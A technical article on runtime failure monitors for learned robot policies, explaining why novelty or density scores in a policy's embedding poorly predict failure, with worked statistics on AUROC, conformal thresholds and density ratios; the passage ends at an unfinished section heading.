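# Novelty and failure in learned robot policies: benign distribution shift and in-distribution failures

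## What a novelty score measures and what counts as a robot failure

A learned robot policy is a program, trained on examples instead of written by hand, that maps camera images, the robot's state and sometimes a written instruction to movements. Such policies still fail often, so engineers run a second program beside them, called a runtime monitor, meant to stop the robot or call a person when an attempt is going wrong. Many monitors measure novelty, which is different from failure. They compare the current observation with earlier ones and raise an alarm when the difference grows too large.

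Two rollouts show the gap (a rollout is one attempt at a task, from start to success, failure or timeout). Both come from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which an arm moves household objects. *RefCloth* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a plain light-grey cloth to the work surface, where the original scenes have none. In one rollout with the cloth, the arm successfully puts a bottle of ketchup in a basket. The cloth fills 14% of one camera's image and 56% of the other's in one frame. π0.5, a large policy from the company Physical Intelligence, succeeded about as often with the cloth as without it. Its success rate stayed at 98% on one set of tasks and went from 99% to 100%, 97% to 95% and 82% to 78% on three others, with 100 attempts per set.

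The other rollout appears in *SAFE* (2025). A related policy, π0-FAST, works on LIBERO tasks after fine-tuning on LIBERO data, with no unfamiliar tablecloth or altered camera. Midway through, the robot drops the pot it is carrying and fails the task. A monitor that responds to unfamiliar images can be expected to sound an alarm at the tablecloth but not in the pot rollout, at least until the pot falls.

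### From demonstrations to an embedding

Most of these policies are trained by imitation learning. People perform a task repeatedly, a recorder stores the camera images and the demonstrator's actions, and training adjusts a neural network until its output resembles the recorded actions. The data sets can be small. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, trained one policy on 200 demonstrations of pushing a T-shaped block in simulation, and another on 15 human videos of pushing a real chair.

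Many recent policies are generative. They refine random numbers, step by step, into a sequence of movements, so the same image can lead to different actions on different runs, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. The output is usually an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions predicted at once. The robot executes the first few actions, looks again and predicts a new chunk. Small errors can carry the robot into positions that no demonstrator visited, where the policy makes larger errors. This is called compounding error, and it can start without any change in the environment. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) lists it alongside changes in the environment as a threat to deployed robots.

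The network compresses the observation into a vector of internal features, the embedding, before producing an action. In the policies of Agia and colleagues, an encoder computes this vector from a cloud of three-dimensional surface points, and another part of the network uses it to generate actions. A vision-language-action model (VLA), a large policy that takes images and a language instruction and outputs actions, has many layers whose features could serve as the embedding. The detector in *SAFE* uses features from the final layer, just before the network decodes them into actions.

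Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) argue in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that novelty in the embedding indicates failure better than novelty in the pixels, because the policy generates its actions from the embedding. An encoder trained to support actions may discard irrelevant details such as the wallpaper, but it may also discard a detail that determines whether the grasp holds, and no score computed on the embedding can recover that detail.

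### Building the score and the alarm

A density score is a number that grows as an embedding becomes less typical of a reference set. To build one, an engineer runs the policy, keeps the successful rollouts, passes their observations through the encoder and fits some description of where the resulting vectors lie. A simple description uses their average μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely they spread in each direction and how the coordinates vary together. The score of a new embedding z is then its squared Mahalanobis distance:

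$$d^2(z) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)$$

Suppose the embedding has only two coordinates, uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. A point three units from the average scores 3²/1² = 9 along the narrow direction but only 3²/3² = 1 along the wide one, where the reference rollouts often vary that much. If the embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution, the logarithm of their density is a constant minus half of d², so ranking points by distance is the same as ranking them by rarity. Agia and colleagues use the square root, which leaves the order of single observations unchanged.

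Real embeddings need not be Gaussian. If the robot succeeds by approaching from the left or from the right, the vectors may form two clusters, and the empty space halfway between them gets the lowest score of all. Other scores avoid this:

- Nearest-neighbour distance averages the distance from the new embedding to its k closest reference embeddings. A cheaper relative, described in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), measures the distance to the nearest cluster centre.
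- Flow-based likelihood trains a network to carry reference embeddings onto Gaussian noise. In the version that Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, propose, the score is the squared length of the noise vector that a new observation produces.
- Random network distillation trains one network to copy the outputs of a second, frozen network with random weights, on reference data only. The copying error is the score.

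All of these need only successful rollouts. Some experiments, including those in *SAFE*, also store embeddings from failed rollouts and subtract the distance to them. The resulting score differs from a pure novelty score because it also uses information about failure.

The alarm needs a threshold, usually a conformal one, which is set from successful rollouts so that new successes of the same kind rarely exceed it. Römer and colleagues collect 50 successful rollouts for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. With 50, an engineer can take the highest score in each rollout, sort the 50 peaks and, for a tolerated false alarm rate of 10%, use the 46th smallest as the threshold (the rank is 51 × 0.9, rounded up). A new success from the same conditions then has at most a 10% chance of exceeding it. With only 10 rollouts, this method cannot guarantee a false alarm rate below 1 in 11. The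 guarantee does not cover missed failures, and it strictly requires separate rollouts for setting the threshold and fitting the score. Römer and colleagues use the same rollouts for both and report that this worked well.

Designs differ in how they treat time. Agia and colleagues sum the scores from the start of the rollout, Römer and colleagues sum only those in a recent window, and Xu and colleagues compare the latest score with a threshold that changes during the task. The final decision is the same. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) describes it as computing a score from the recent observations and actions and calling the behaviour abnormal if the score exceeds λ. The paper then treats "abnormal" as a detected failure. Xu and colleagues justify this step by arguing that failures lie outside the training data because those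 data consist of successes. That may often be true, but behaviour outside the training data is not necessarily a failure.

### Four kinds of rollout

Sorting rollouts by starting scene and by outcome gives four cells. "In-distribution" here means like the reference data, and "out-of-distribution" (OOD) means unlike it.

| | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar starting scene** | Ordinary success | In-distribution failure (the dropped pot) |
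| **Novel starting scene** | Benign shift (ketchup on the new cloth) | Failure in a novel scene |

A monitor that judged the novelty of the opening scene perfectly would still be wrong about every benign shift and every in-distribution failure. *RAFAIL* (Schneider, Welte and Rayyes, 2026) describes both errors, with harmless scene changes triggering alerts and subtle mistakes in handling objects going unnoticed. *EQC* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) lists slipping contact, hidden objects and compounding error as the usual causes of failure in ordinary setups, none of which requires anything unusual in the opening image. Römer and colleagues sort their rollouts into the same four cells to test their scores.

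Whether a shift is benign depends on the policy. The cloth that barely affected π0.5 cut the success of its predecessor π0 on the long tasks from 79% to 43%. For π0 on those tasks, the cloth is a harmful shift, meaning a departure from the reference data that lowers success. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) shows the same dependence on real robots, where one policy succeeds after a large change in surface appearance and a baseline policy fails. Agia and colleagues object to embedding scores in general because they measure how atypical a state is, not how the policy behaves in it. The objection holds even when the embedding comes from the policy's own encoder, because the score still doesn't use the part of the policy that chooses the actions.

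A failure in a novel scene is also weak evidence that the novelty caused it. In *HABIT* (2026), researchers surrounded a real robot's workspace with a nature backdrop that was not in its training data. The robot's success rate stayed at 65% for sorting waste and went from 70% to 65% for storing food. With the backdrop, 35% of waste-sorting attempts failed because of manipulation errors. Those attempts belong in the bottom right cell of the table, even though the robot failed just as often without the backdrop. To tell whether a shift is harmful, one has to compare success rates with and without it rather than rely on a single rollout.

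### Familiar compared with what, and when

"Familiar" only has meaning relative to a specified reference set. The obvious candidates are the demonstrations and the policy's own successful rollouts, which differ because a policy moves less cleanly than the person it imitates. When Agia and colleagues set a threshold from demonstrations instead of rollouts, false alarms rose significantly. They attribute this to the policy visiting states that the demonstrators did not, even when it succeeds. Their score in that test measured the consistency of successive actions rather than density, but the same explanation applies to density scores.

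Whether a rollout counts as novel also depends on the conditions under which the rollouts used to set the threshold were collected. Xu and colleagues trained a two-armed robot to clean up a spill with white and grey towels, then tested it with a green one. It typically failed with the green towel, though it could succeed. They set thresholds in two ways, once from successes in the ordinary setting alone and once from successes in each setting separately. A successful green-towel rollout counts as a departure from normal under the first method but helps define what is normal under the second.

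Whether a failure counts as in-distribution may depend on when the rollout is judged. The dropped pot is an in-distribution failure because the rollout starts in a familiar scene, but the scene after the drop may be unfamiliar because no successful rollout leaves the pot there. In *SAFE*, the features of that rollout start apart from those of failing rollouts and move in among them after the drop. This evidence comes from a two-dimensional t-SNE plot, which preserves neighbourhoods better than distances, so it does not measure how rare the later embeddings are. Xu and colleagues track a score over time, and it rises abruptly when their simulated gripper loses a square it should place on a peg. In another of their tests, the camera jumps 10 cm upward partway through, so a familiar rollout becomes novel for reasons unrelated to the robot's behaviour.

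An in-distribution failure can therefore still set off a novelty alarm if the mistake changes the camera images enough to change the embedding. Later observations may or may not stay familiar, depending on the failure.

### Detecting a failure and predicting one

The studies define failure by task outcome. Agia and colleagues count a rollout as a failure if the task is incomplete when time runs out. This definition avoids disputes about when the failure occurred, and a robot that drops a cup, picks it up again and finishes has succeeded. But it also counts some undesirable behavior as success. Their robot sometimes damaged a box's lids while closing it, and they removed those rollouts from the reference set by hand so that the monitor would not treat damage as normal.

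An outcome label doesn't specify when the alarm should sound. Suppose a gripper loses a cup for good 20 seconds into a 60-second attempt. An alarm at 25 seconds detects a failure that has in effect already occurred, while an alarm at 15 seconds predicts it. Most scoring rules give both the same credit because they count any alarm during a failed rollout as correct. Researchers therefore report detection time as well, but detection time alone is misleading because a monitor that sounds at the first instant of every rollout gets a perfect one. Römer and colleagues propose a measure that reduces the credit for a correct alarm by the share of the time limit already used, so an alarm 30% of the way through earns 0.7.

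They also found that scores summed from the start of a rollout can look accurate because failed rollouts tend to run until the time limit, which makes their sums larger. Such a monitor detects failure largely by the rollout's length, which is of little use to someone who wants to step in before a failure.

### The metrics, on ten rollouts

Take ten invented rollouts and record the highest novelty score in each.

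| Highest score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | familiar | familiar | familiar | familiar | familiar | novel | novel | novel | novel | novel |
| Outcome | success | failure | success | success | failure | success | success | failure | success | failure |

If the alarm sounds for scores above 7, it catches two of the four failures, so the true positive rate (TPR), the share of failed rollouts that raise an alarm, is 0.5. It stays silent in five of the six successes, so the true negative rate (TNR) is 0.83 and the false alarm rate is 0.17. Balanced accuracy is the average of TPR and TNR, here 0.67. It is more informative than plain accuracy when failures are rare. For a policy that succeeds 95% of the time, a monitor that never raises an alarm has an accuracy of 0.95 but a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

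Lowering the threshold to 4 catches one more failure, for a total of three, and raises the false alarm rate to 0.5. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, and chance level is 0.5. The table contains 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one failure and one success. The failure has the higher score in 15 of them, so the AUROC for failure is 0.625.

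The AUROC changes if "positive" means a novel scene instead of a failed rollout. Every novel rollout in the table scores higher than every familiar one, so the same ten scores give an AUROC of 1.0 for novelty. The robot fails in two of the five familiar scenes and two of the five novel ones.

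## Theory: how far a density score can predict failure

A novelty score can predict failure poorly for two reasons. The embedding may not contain the difference between a success and a failure, or it may contain the difference but the score may not use it. Statistics has an exact result for each case, and neither result is specific to robots.

### The ceiling set by the embedding

Suppose a monitor reads an embedding z and sounds the alarm whenever z lies in some region A of feature space. Let F(A) be the share of failures whose embeddings lie in A, and S(A) the share of successes. Then F(A) is the TPR and S(A) is the false alarm rate, so

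$$\text{TPR} - \text{false alarm rate} = F(A) - S(A) \;\le\; \max_B\,[F(B)-S(B)] = \mathrm{TV}(F,S)$$

The quantity on the right is the total variation distance, the largest gap for any region B. It is 0 if successes and failures have the same distribution of embeddings and 1 if they never overlap. The inequality holds because A is one of the candidates for B. Randomizing the alarm doesn't help, because that only averages the gaps of different regions. If failures have density f and successes have density s, the best region contains every point where f is larger than s.

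Take an invented task, lifting a cup, and suppose that the embeddings fall into four regions of equal volume.

| Region | Share of successes | Share of failures | Failure share ÷ success share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm grasp, usual table | 40% | 5% | 0.125 |
| Grasp near the rim, usual table | 30% | 60% | 2 |
| New tablecloth | 25% | 5% | 0.2 |
| Cup knocked over | 5% | 30% | 6 |

The rim and knocked-over regions each contain a larger share of failures than of successes, so the total variation distance is (0.60 − 0.30) + (0.30 − 0.05) = 0.55. An alarm that sounds in those two regions catches 90% of failures but also sounds in 35% of successes. No alarm based only on the region can have a larger gap between these two rates. Balanced accuracy is (1 + gap)/2, so it cannot exceed 0.775 for such an alarm.

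The same inequality also limits AUROC. On a plot of TPR against false alarm rate, no detector's curve can rise more than TV above the diagonal. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) describes this limit and uses the inequality to bound attacks on the privacy of generative models. The area under the limiting line is ½ + TV − TV²/2, a formula that also appears in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023). For the cup task, this gives an upper limit of 0.90. Even the best possible score may not reach this limit, and in the cup task the best AUROC is 0.81.

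Failures that look like successes reduce the highest TPR a monitor can reach at a given false alarm rate. Suppose a share v of failures produces embeddings distributed exactly like those of successes, and let G describe the remaining failures. Then F = vS + (1 − v)G, and the gap F(A) − S(A) for any region A is (1 − v)[G(A) − S(A)], which is at most 1 − v. If v is 30% and the false alarm rate is 5%, the TPR can be at most 71.5%. Of that, 1.5 points come from chance detections, because the monitor sounds in 5% of the look-alike failures, just as it does in 5% of the successes. A classifier trained on thousands of labelled failures would face the same limit if it used the same embedding.

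The encoder can create such look-alikes by discarding the relevant detail. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, then used the Mahalanobis distance on its features to detect pictures of dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because nothing in the training had required features that separate dogs from cats. With four larger classifiers, they also trained an "oracle", a linear classifier given features from both familiar and novel images, but it could not cleanly separate the harder sets. A non-linear classifier might do better on the same features, so the oracle's error only approximates the true limit. These experiments concern new kinds of image, not robot failures. Still, training a policy to copy demonstrators does little to make it represent a difference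 that never changed what a demonstrator did.

Engineers can estimate a lower bound on the ceiling. Apart from sampling error, the total variation distance is at least as large as any classifier's TPR minus its false alarm rate on held-out embeddings. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) shows how to adjust the bound for sampling error. A good detector therefore proves that the embedding contains information about failure, but a bad one is much weaker evidence that the information is absent, because a better detector might find it.

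The ceiling also depends on how much of the rollout the monitor receives. A history up to second 20 includes the history up to second 10, so the distance between successes and failures can only stay the same or grow as the history gets longer. At the first image, the distance may be close to zero, because a generative policy can succeed once and fail once from the same starting scene, and no function of that image's embedding can separate the two rollouts.

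More embeddings can make up for a weak signal. Suppose a region contains 20% of the embeddings from successes and 25% of those from failures. Among n independent embeddings from each group, the expected counts differ by 0.05n, while the random variation in the counts grows only with the square root of n. With several hundred embeddings, the difference starts to become clear. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* makes the same kind of argument about collecting more text. But consecutive camera frames are far from independent, and a hundred frames of a stationary gripper contain little more information than one. Compounding error may also eventually push a failing robot into a recognisable state, depending on the task.

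### The best score is a ratio of densities

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, gives the best alarm for a given embedding. Among all alarms with the same false alarm rate, the one with the highest TPR sounds when f(z)/s(z), the density of failures divided by the density of successes, exceeds a cutoff. Flagging a region of the embedding space adds its share of successes to the false alarm rate and its share of failures to the TPR, so the best alarm flags the regions with the highest ratio first.

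In the cup task, the ratio flags the knocked-over region first, which catches 30% of failures at a false alarm rate of 5%. Adding the rim region raises these figures to 90% and 35%. A density score also flags the knocked-over region first, since successes are rarest there, but then adds the next-rarest region, the new tablecloth. It then catches only 35% of failures, at a false alarm rate of 30%. Over all thresholds, the ratio has an AUROC of 0.81 and the density score has 0.67. Both scores use the same embedding and exact densities, so the difference comes entirely from using density instead of the ratio.

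The two rankings agree if failures have the same density everywhere. The ratio is then a constant divided by s(z), so both scores rank the rarest successes first. Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, point out that thresholding the density is optimal under this assumption. They add that it can perform arbitrarily badly when the novelties are far from uniform and overlap heavily with the normal data. In a particular case, it is enough for the ratio to fall whenever s rises. But if f varies at all, the rankings will disagree for some distribution of successes. Uniform density is therefore the only assumption about failures that guarantees agreement for every distribution of successes.

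Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, show what a density threshold is implicitly doing. Mix real observations with artificial points drawn from a chosen reference distribution μ, with ρ artificial points for every real one. At a place where the real observations have density h relative to μ, the probability that a point is real is

$$P(\text{real}\mid z) = \frac{h(z)}{h(z)+\rho}$$

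This exceeds one half exactly when h(z) is greater than ρ, so thresholding a density at ρ gives the same answer as the best classifier for telling real observations from artificial ones. The choice of μ matters as much as the choice of threshold. Steinwart and colleagues note that many popular methods, including Gaussian mixtures and nearest-neighbour density estimates, implicitly use a uniform μ.

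Using a density score to detect robot failures amounts to training a detector on imaginary failures spread evenly through feature space. Most of these would look unlike anything a robot's camera records. Many real failures are close to successes in feature space, as a slipping grasp is to a firm one.

The argument also relies on the reference set representing all successes. Suppose the engineer collected the reference rollouts before anyone put the new cloth on the table. The reference density in the new cloth's region is then zero, so the score ranks that region as the most suspicious of the four. The first alarms sound in 25% of successes and 5% of failures, which is worse than random, and the AUROC drops from 0.67 to 0.60. This would happen even if the density model described the reference rollouts perfectly.

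Xu and colleagues argue that failures lie outside successful data, which amounts to assuming that f and s never overlap. If this were true and the reference set covered every success, the total variation distance would be 1 and a density score could predict failure perfectly. The assumption fails in the cup task, where every region contains both successes and failures. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar overlap in image classifiers, which are often right on novel inputs and wrong on familiar ones.

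Even a better score needs some assumption about failures. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that no method can guarantee better-than-chance detection without assumptions about which departures from the data matter. For example, once an engineer has fixed an alarm region, a failure whose embeddings stay outside it triggers no alarm, and the engineer cannot rule out such a failure from successful rollouts alone.

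Unlabelled rollouts can supply part of what is missing. Scott and Blanchard suppose that a share π of a mixed sample is novel and the rest follows the normal distribution. With failures in the role of novelties, the density of the mixture divided by the density of successes is

$$\frac{(1-\pi)s(z)+\pi f(z)}{s(z)} = (1-\pi)+\pi\,\frac{f(z)}{s(z)}$$

The right side increases with f/s, so a classifier trained to distinguish known successes from unlabelled deployment rollouts would learn the optimal ranking without any failure labels. However, when failures are rare, small errors on the mixed problem have a large effect. At π = 5%, one extra percentage point of error on that problem can add 20 percentage points to the share of failures missed. The successes in the mixed sample must also look like the known ones, because if deployment introduces new tablecloths, the classifier will learn to detect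 those instead of failures.

Measured results vary widely, as this theory allows. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) tested novelty scores for π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO that moves the objects, changes the surroundings or alters how objects look. The scores were fitted on 50 successful rollouts in the original scenes for each of four task sets, then tested on 500 rollouts for each of 12 combinations of task set and change. Distance to the nearest cluster centre had an AUROC for failure of 0.948 on one combination and 0.362 on another, where successes usually looked more novel than failures. The AUROC of random network distillation ranged from 0.542 to 0.968.

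Novelty can also predict failure very well. In the same study, a policy fine-tuned to pick up a green cup with a real arm had to pick up a black one, and random network distillation beat the four other methods with an AUROC of 0.948. Lee and Har suggest that novelty may track failure more closely when there is only one constrained task. That is plausible, but the test had just 50 rollouts and one kind of change.

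### Rarity depends on the coordinates

A density is an amount of probability per unit of volume, so it changes when the volume does. If an invertible map g turns the embedding z into new coordinates, then

$$p_{\text{new}}(g(z)) = \frac{p_{\text{old}}(z)}{|\det J_g(z)|}$$

where the determinant measures how much g stretches space around z. Stretch a neighbourhood tenfold and its density falls to a tenth, although exactly the same rollouts land there.

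Suppose a second encoder records grip position in finer detail and spreads the rim region over ten times its volume. The region still contains 30% of successes, but their density drops from 30 to 3, below the 5 of the knocked-over region. The density score now flags rim grasps first and knocked-over cups second. Flagging both gives a TPR of 90% at a false alarm rate of 35%, the best possible at that rate. A third encoder might stretch the firm-grasp region a hundredfold, and the score would then rank the most ordinary successes as the rarest. The ratio f/s is the same under all three encoders, because stretching a region divides both densities by the same number.

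Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that a change of coordinates can give points almost any densities. For any strictly positive density on a convex space and any continuous score that stays above some positive number, an invertible change of coordinates makes the density of every point equal its score. The construction stretches a single coordinate at each point by the ratio of the old density to the desired one. Stretching divides the old density by this ratio, which leaves the desired density. Such a change can reverse the ranking of normal and abnormal points without destroying any information.

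Forcing the embedding into a standard distribution, such as a Gaussian, does not remove the problem. Le Lan and Dinh show that in two or more dimensions, a map can swap the densities of a normal point and an abnormal one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. They also argue that keeping only task-relevant information is not enough, because a map can distort the relevant coordinates too.

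Their results concern what could happen, and nobody designs an encoder to mislead a monitor. Training for control might even help, if it stretches the directions in which small differences change the right action and compresses those that don't matter. That is roughly the hope behind scoring the policy's own embedding. The theorem doesn't rule it out, but does mean it needs to be tested for each encoder. In principle, there is nearly always an encoder that spreads failures evenly, which makes the density score optimal, but building it on purpose would require knowing where the failures are.

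Some scores depend less on the choice of coordinates than others. If the embedding undergoes any invertible linear map and the mean and covariance are refitted, every Mahalanobis distance stays the same, because the new covariance cancels the effect of the map. With nearest-neighbour distance, multiplying one coordinate by ten can change which rollout looks most unusual. A non-linear map generally changes both scores, and two encoders trained differently will usually differ in a non-linear way.

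Experiments on image classifiers show this dependence. *CORE* (2026) compares several families of detector on convolutional networks and transformers, two common designs for image encoders, and reports that performance differed most between the two designs for scores based on feature distances. Li and colleagues found that restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions in feature space raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but they had to use the novel images to find those directions. The 32 directions chosen for one set of novel images improved detection of that set but worsened detection of two others.

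### What the conformal guarantee covers

A conformal threshold is valid whatever the score and whatever the encoder, which makes it easy to read too much into it. The rule of picking one of the sorted calibration peaks rests on symmetry alone. M calibration successes and one new success are exchangeable if shuffling them would not change their joint distribution, as when they are independent attempts under the same conditions. The new peak is then equally likely to have any of the M + 1 ranks, leaving ties aside. For a tolerated false alarm rate δ, the threshold is the k-th smallest calibration peak, with k = (M + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up. The new peak exceeds it only if its rank is above k, so

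$$P(\text{alarm at any time} \mid \text{new exchangeable success}) = \frac{M+1-k}{M+1} \le \delta$$

The probability in this statement averages over the choice of calibration rollouts as well as over new ones. Agia stresses that the guarantee may not hold exactly for a single calibration set. With few rollouts, the true false alarm rate can differ greatly from the nominal one. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* uses 19 successes to set the threshold for δ = 5%, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 peaks. The chance that all 19 fall in the lower 90% of the distribution is 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%. About one calibration in seven would therefore give the monitor a true false alarm rate above 10%, twice the nominal rate.

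The symmetry must also hold between whole rollouts, because frames within one rollout depend on each other. Agia's score is a running sum of non-negative terms, so its final value is its highest, and comparing that value with a threshold covers the whole rollout. Setting a separate 95% threshold at each time step would not guarantee a 5% false-alarm rate per successful rollout, because each rollout has many chances to cross a threshold. Römer and colleagues tried three kinds of threshold, and their guarantee covers all but the one that takes a separate quantile at each time step. With that threshold, their combined detector raised no alarm in 65% of successful rollouts, compared with 84% and 87% for the other two.

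Even 87% is below the nominal level. They averaged over tolerated false alarm rates from 1% to 10%, so exchangeable successful rollouts should have raised no alarm at least 94.5% of the time on average. Two departures from the theorem's assumptions could explain the shortfall. The test set includes deliberately altered scenes, and they used the same rollouts to fit one of the scores and to set the thresholds.

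The derivation does not involve failures, so the guarantee implies little about them. If the density score were replaced with a random number drawn once per rollout, calibration would work just as well, and a new success would still raise an alarm at most δ of the time, but so would a failure. Agia adds that calibrating on successes also does not guarantee that successes in unfamiliar conditions will raise no alarm, and that stronger guarantees would require failure data or assumptions about those conditions.

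Shifted successes can therefore raise the false alarm rate well above δ. Let w be the share of successes that come from shifted conditions, and let b be the probability that such a success raises an alarm. The remaining successes obey the guarantee, so

$$\text{false alarm rate} \le (1-w)\,\delta + w\,b$$

With δ = 5% and b = 90%, the bound is 13.5% when a tenth of successes are shifted (w = 10%). To keep it under 10%, w must stay below about 6%. Only shifted rollouts that still succeed count toward w, so a scene change that makes the robot fail every time adds nothing to it.

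One response is to include altered scenes in the calibration set. *SAFECAST* (2026) does this for a VLA failure detector and reports better detection under shift, but it also trains the detector on altered scenes, so the improvement doesn't come from the threshold alone. Raising the threshold of a pure novelty score above the scores of harmless novelty can make the score useless, as an example with round numbers shows.

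### One thousand rollouts

In an invented example, a robot makes 1,000 attempts at a task, 600 in familiar scenes and 400 in novel ones. It fails in 60 of the familiar attempts and 160 of the novel ones. The density score raises an alarm in 5% of successes and 30% of failures in familiar scenes, and in 90% of both successes and failures in novel scenes.

| | Rollouts | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, success | 540 | 27 |
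| Familiar, failure | 60 | 18 |
| Novel, success | 240 | 216 |
| Novel, failure | 160 | 144 |

The score looks strong as a novelty detector, flagging 360 of 400 novel rollouts (90%) and only 45 of 600 familiar ones (7.5%). As a failure detector, it catches 162 of 220 failures (a TPR of 73.6%) but also raises an alarm in 243 of 780 successes (a false alarm rate of 31.2%). Of its 405 alarms, 162 precede or accompany a failure, so its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 40%. The false alarm rate is high even though the calibration worked as intended, with alarms in 5% of familiar successes. Novel scenes supply 30.8% of all successes, and the score flags 90% of those, so the overall rate is 0.692 × 5% + 0.308 × 90% = 31.2%.

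In novel scenes, the alarm does not help predict failure, because the robot fails in 40% of rollouts with an alarm and in 40% of those without one. In familiar scenes, the chance of failure rises from 10% to 40% when the alarm sounds, but the alarm misses 42 of the 60 failures.

Improving the novelty detector barely changes this. A perfect detector would flag all 400 novel rollouts and none of the familiar ones, giving a TPR for failure of 72.7%, a false alarm rate of 30.8% and a precision of 40%. It would also miss the 18 familiar failures that the imperfect score happened to catch.

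The results depend heavily on how often the robot meets novel scenes. In the next table, the failure and alarm rates within each group stay fixed, and only the share of novel scenes changes.

| Share of novel rollouts | Rollouts that fail | TPR | False alarm rate | TPR minus false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 25.0 points |
| 10% | 13% | 48.5% | 10.9% | 37.6 points |
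| 40% | 22% | 73.6% | 31.2% | 42.5 points |
| 70% | 31% | 84.2% | 56.7% | 27.5 points |
| 100% | 40% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0 points |

The TPR rises from 30% to 90% without any change in the score or the policy. A researcher who adds more novel scenes to a test can report that the monitor catches more failures, but the false alarm rate rises too. The gap between the TPR and the false alarm rate is widest in the middle of the table, where novelty partly separates a group with many failures from a group with few. When every scene is novel, the gap disappears. Precision stays at 40% in every row only because, in this example, the same share of alarms happens to be correct on familiar scenes (18 of 45) and novel ones (144 of 360).

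Suppose the engineer recalibrates on all 780 successes, familiar and novel, and again allows false alarms in 5% of them, or 39. If the new threshold is so high that only novel rollouts exceed it, all 39 false alarms come from the 240 novel successes, a rate of 16.25%. In novel scenes the score doesn't depend on the outcome, so alarms also sound in 16.25% of the 160 novel failures, or 26 of them. The false alarm rate is back at 5%, but the TPR has fallen from 73.6% to 11.8%.

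The policy's robustness matters even more than the mix of novel and familiar rollouts. With the original threshold and 400 novel rollouts, the monitor still raises 405 alarms if a sturdier policy fails in only 10% of the novel rollouts, the same rate as in familiar scenes. It still looks strong as a novelty detector, flagging 90% of novel rollouts and 7.5% of familiar ones. But as a failure predictor, its precision falls to 13.3% and its false alarm rate rises to 39%. For a fragile policy that fails in 90% of the same novel rollouts, precision is 84.4% and the false alarm rate is 10.9%.

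## Tests that define shift by its effect on performance

Several research groups now test whether a model performs worse on an input instead of whether the input comes from a different distribution. They do so because the same set of novelty alarms can mostly coincide with failures when the policy is fragile, yet be mostly false alarms when it is robust.

### A model's scope

Guérin and colleagues made this case in 2022 with image classifiers. They argue that nobody can say where a training distribution ends. One of their classifiers correctly classified 93.7% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. As they brightened the images in three steps, its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. The images could be said to become OOD at any of these steps. Asking people to label the OOD images doesn't resolve this, because images that are hard for people need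 not be hard for the network.

Their alternative is the model's scope, the set of inputs on which the model f gives the correct answer Ω(x):

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

In out-of-model-scope detection, a monitor should reject every input outside the model's scope, which is the set of inputs the model handles correctly. This set has an exact boundary, which changes when the model is retrained. The idea needs some adjustment for robots because many different actions can be correct, success depends on a whole sequence of actions, and a generative policy has only some probability of success in a given scene.

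Guérin and colleagues tested how well novelty stands in for error by pairing each of three image collections (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house numbers of SVHN) with nine kinds of OOD data. These included unfamiliar categories, blurred or brightened images, and adversarial images altered to fool the network. With two networks, this gave 54 scenarios. They first simulated a perfect novelty detector, which rejects every OOD image and accepts every other one. Even with unfamiliar categories, where the classifier is always wrong, this detector missed more than 7% of all errors in at least half of the experiments, because the classifier also made mistakes on ordinary images. In the experiments with altered or adversarial images, the detector caught a smaller share of errors and also rejected many correct predictions.

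They then compared six real monitors and found that the ranking depended on whether the goal was to catch errors or OOD images. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the features of the training images, caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of OOD images. An engineer who chose a monitor only for detecting OOD images could have passed it over. The comparison favors the other five monitors, because each used the threshold that worked best in hindsight.

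Outside-the-Box caught 77% of the classifier's errors when fitted only to training images that the classifier got right, up from 75%, with precision almost unchanged at 68%. Robot engineers do something similar when they fit a score only to successful rollouts.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared the Mahalanobis distance (a density score) with a very simple score, the probability that the classifier assigns to the class it predicts. They measured the error rate among the predictions that a monitor accepts, averaged over all thresholds. The distance did worse on CIFAR-100 images showing new subtypes of familiar categories, where the average error rate was 15.8%, against 7.0% with the simple score. It did better on house-number images containing digits that the classifier had never learned, at 12.4% against 14.7%.

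A new tablecloth is more like the new subtypes than the unknown digits, because the robot's task still has a correct solution that the policy may have learned. But the simple score can't be applied directly to many robot policies, because they output continuous movements and don't assign probabilities to a list of answers.

### A performance bound for robots

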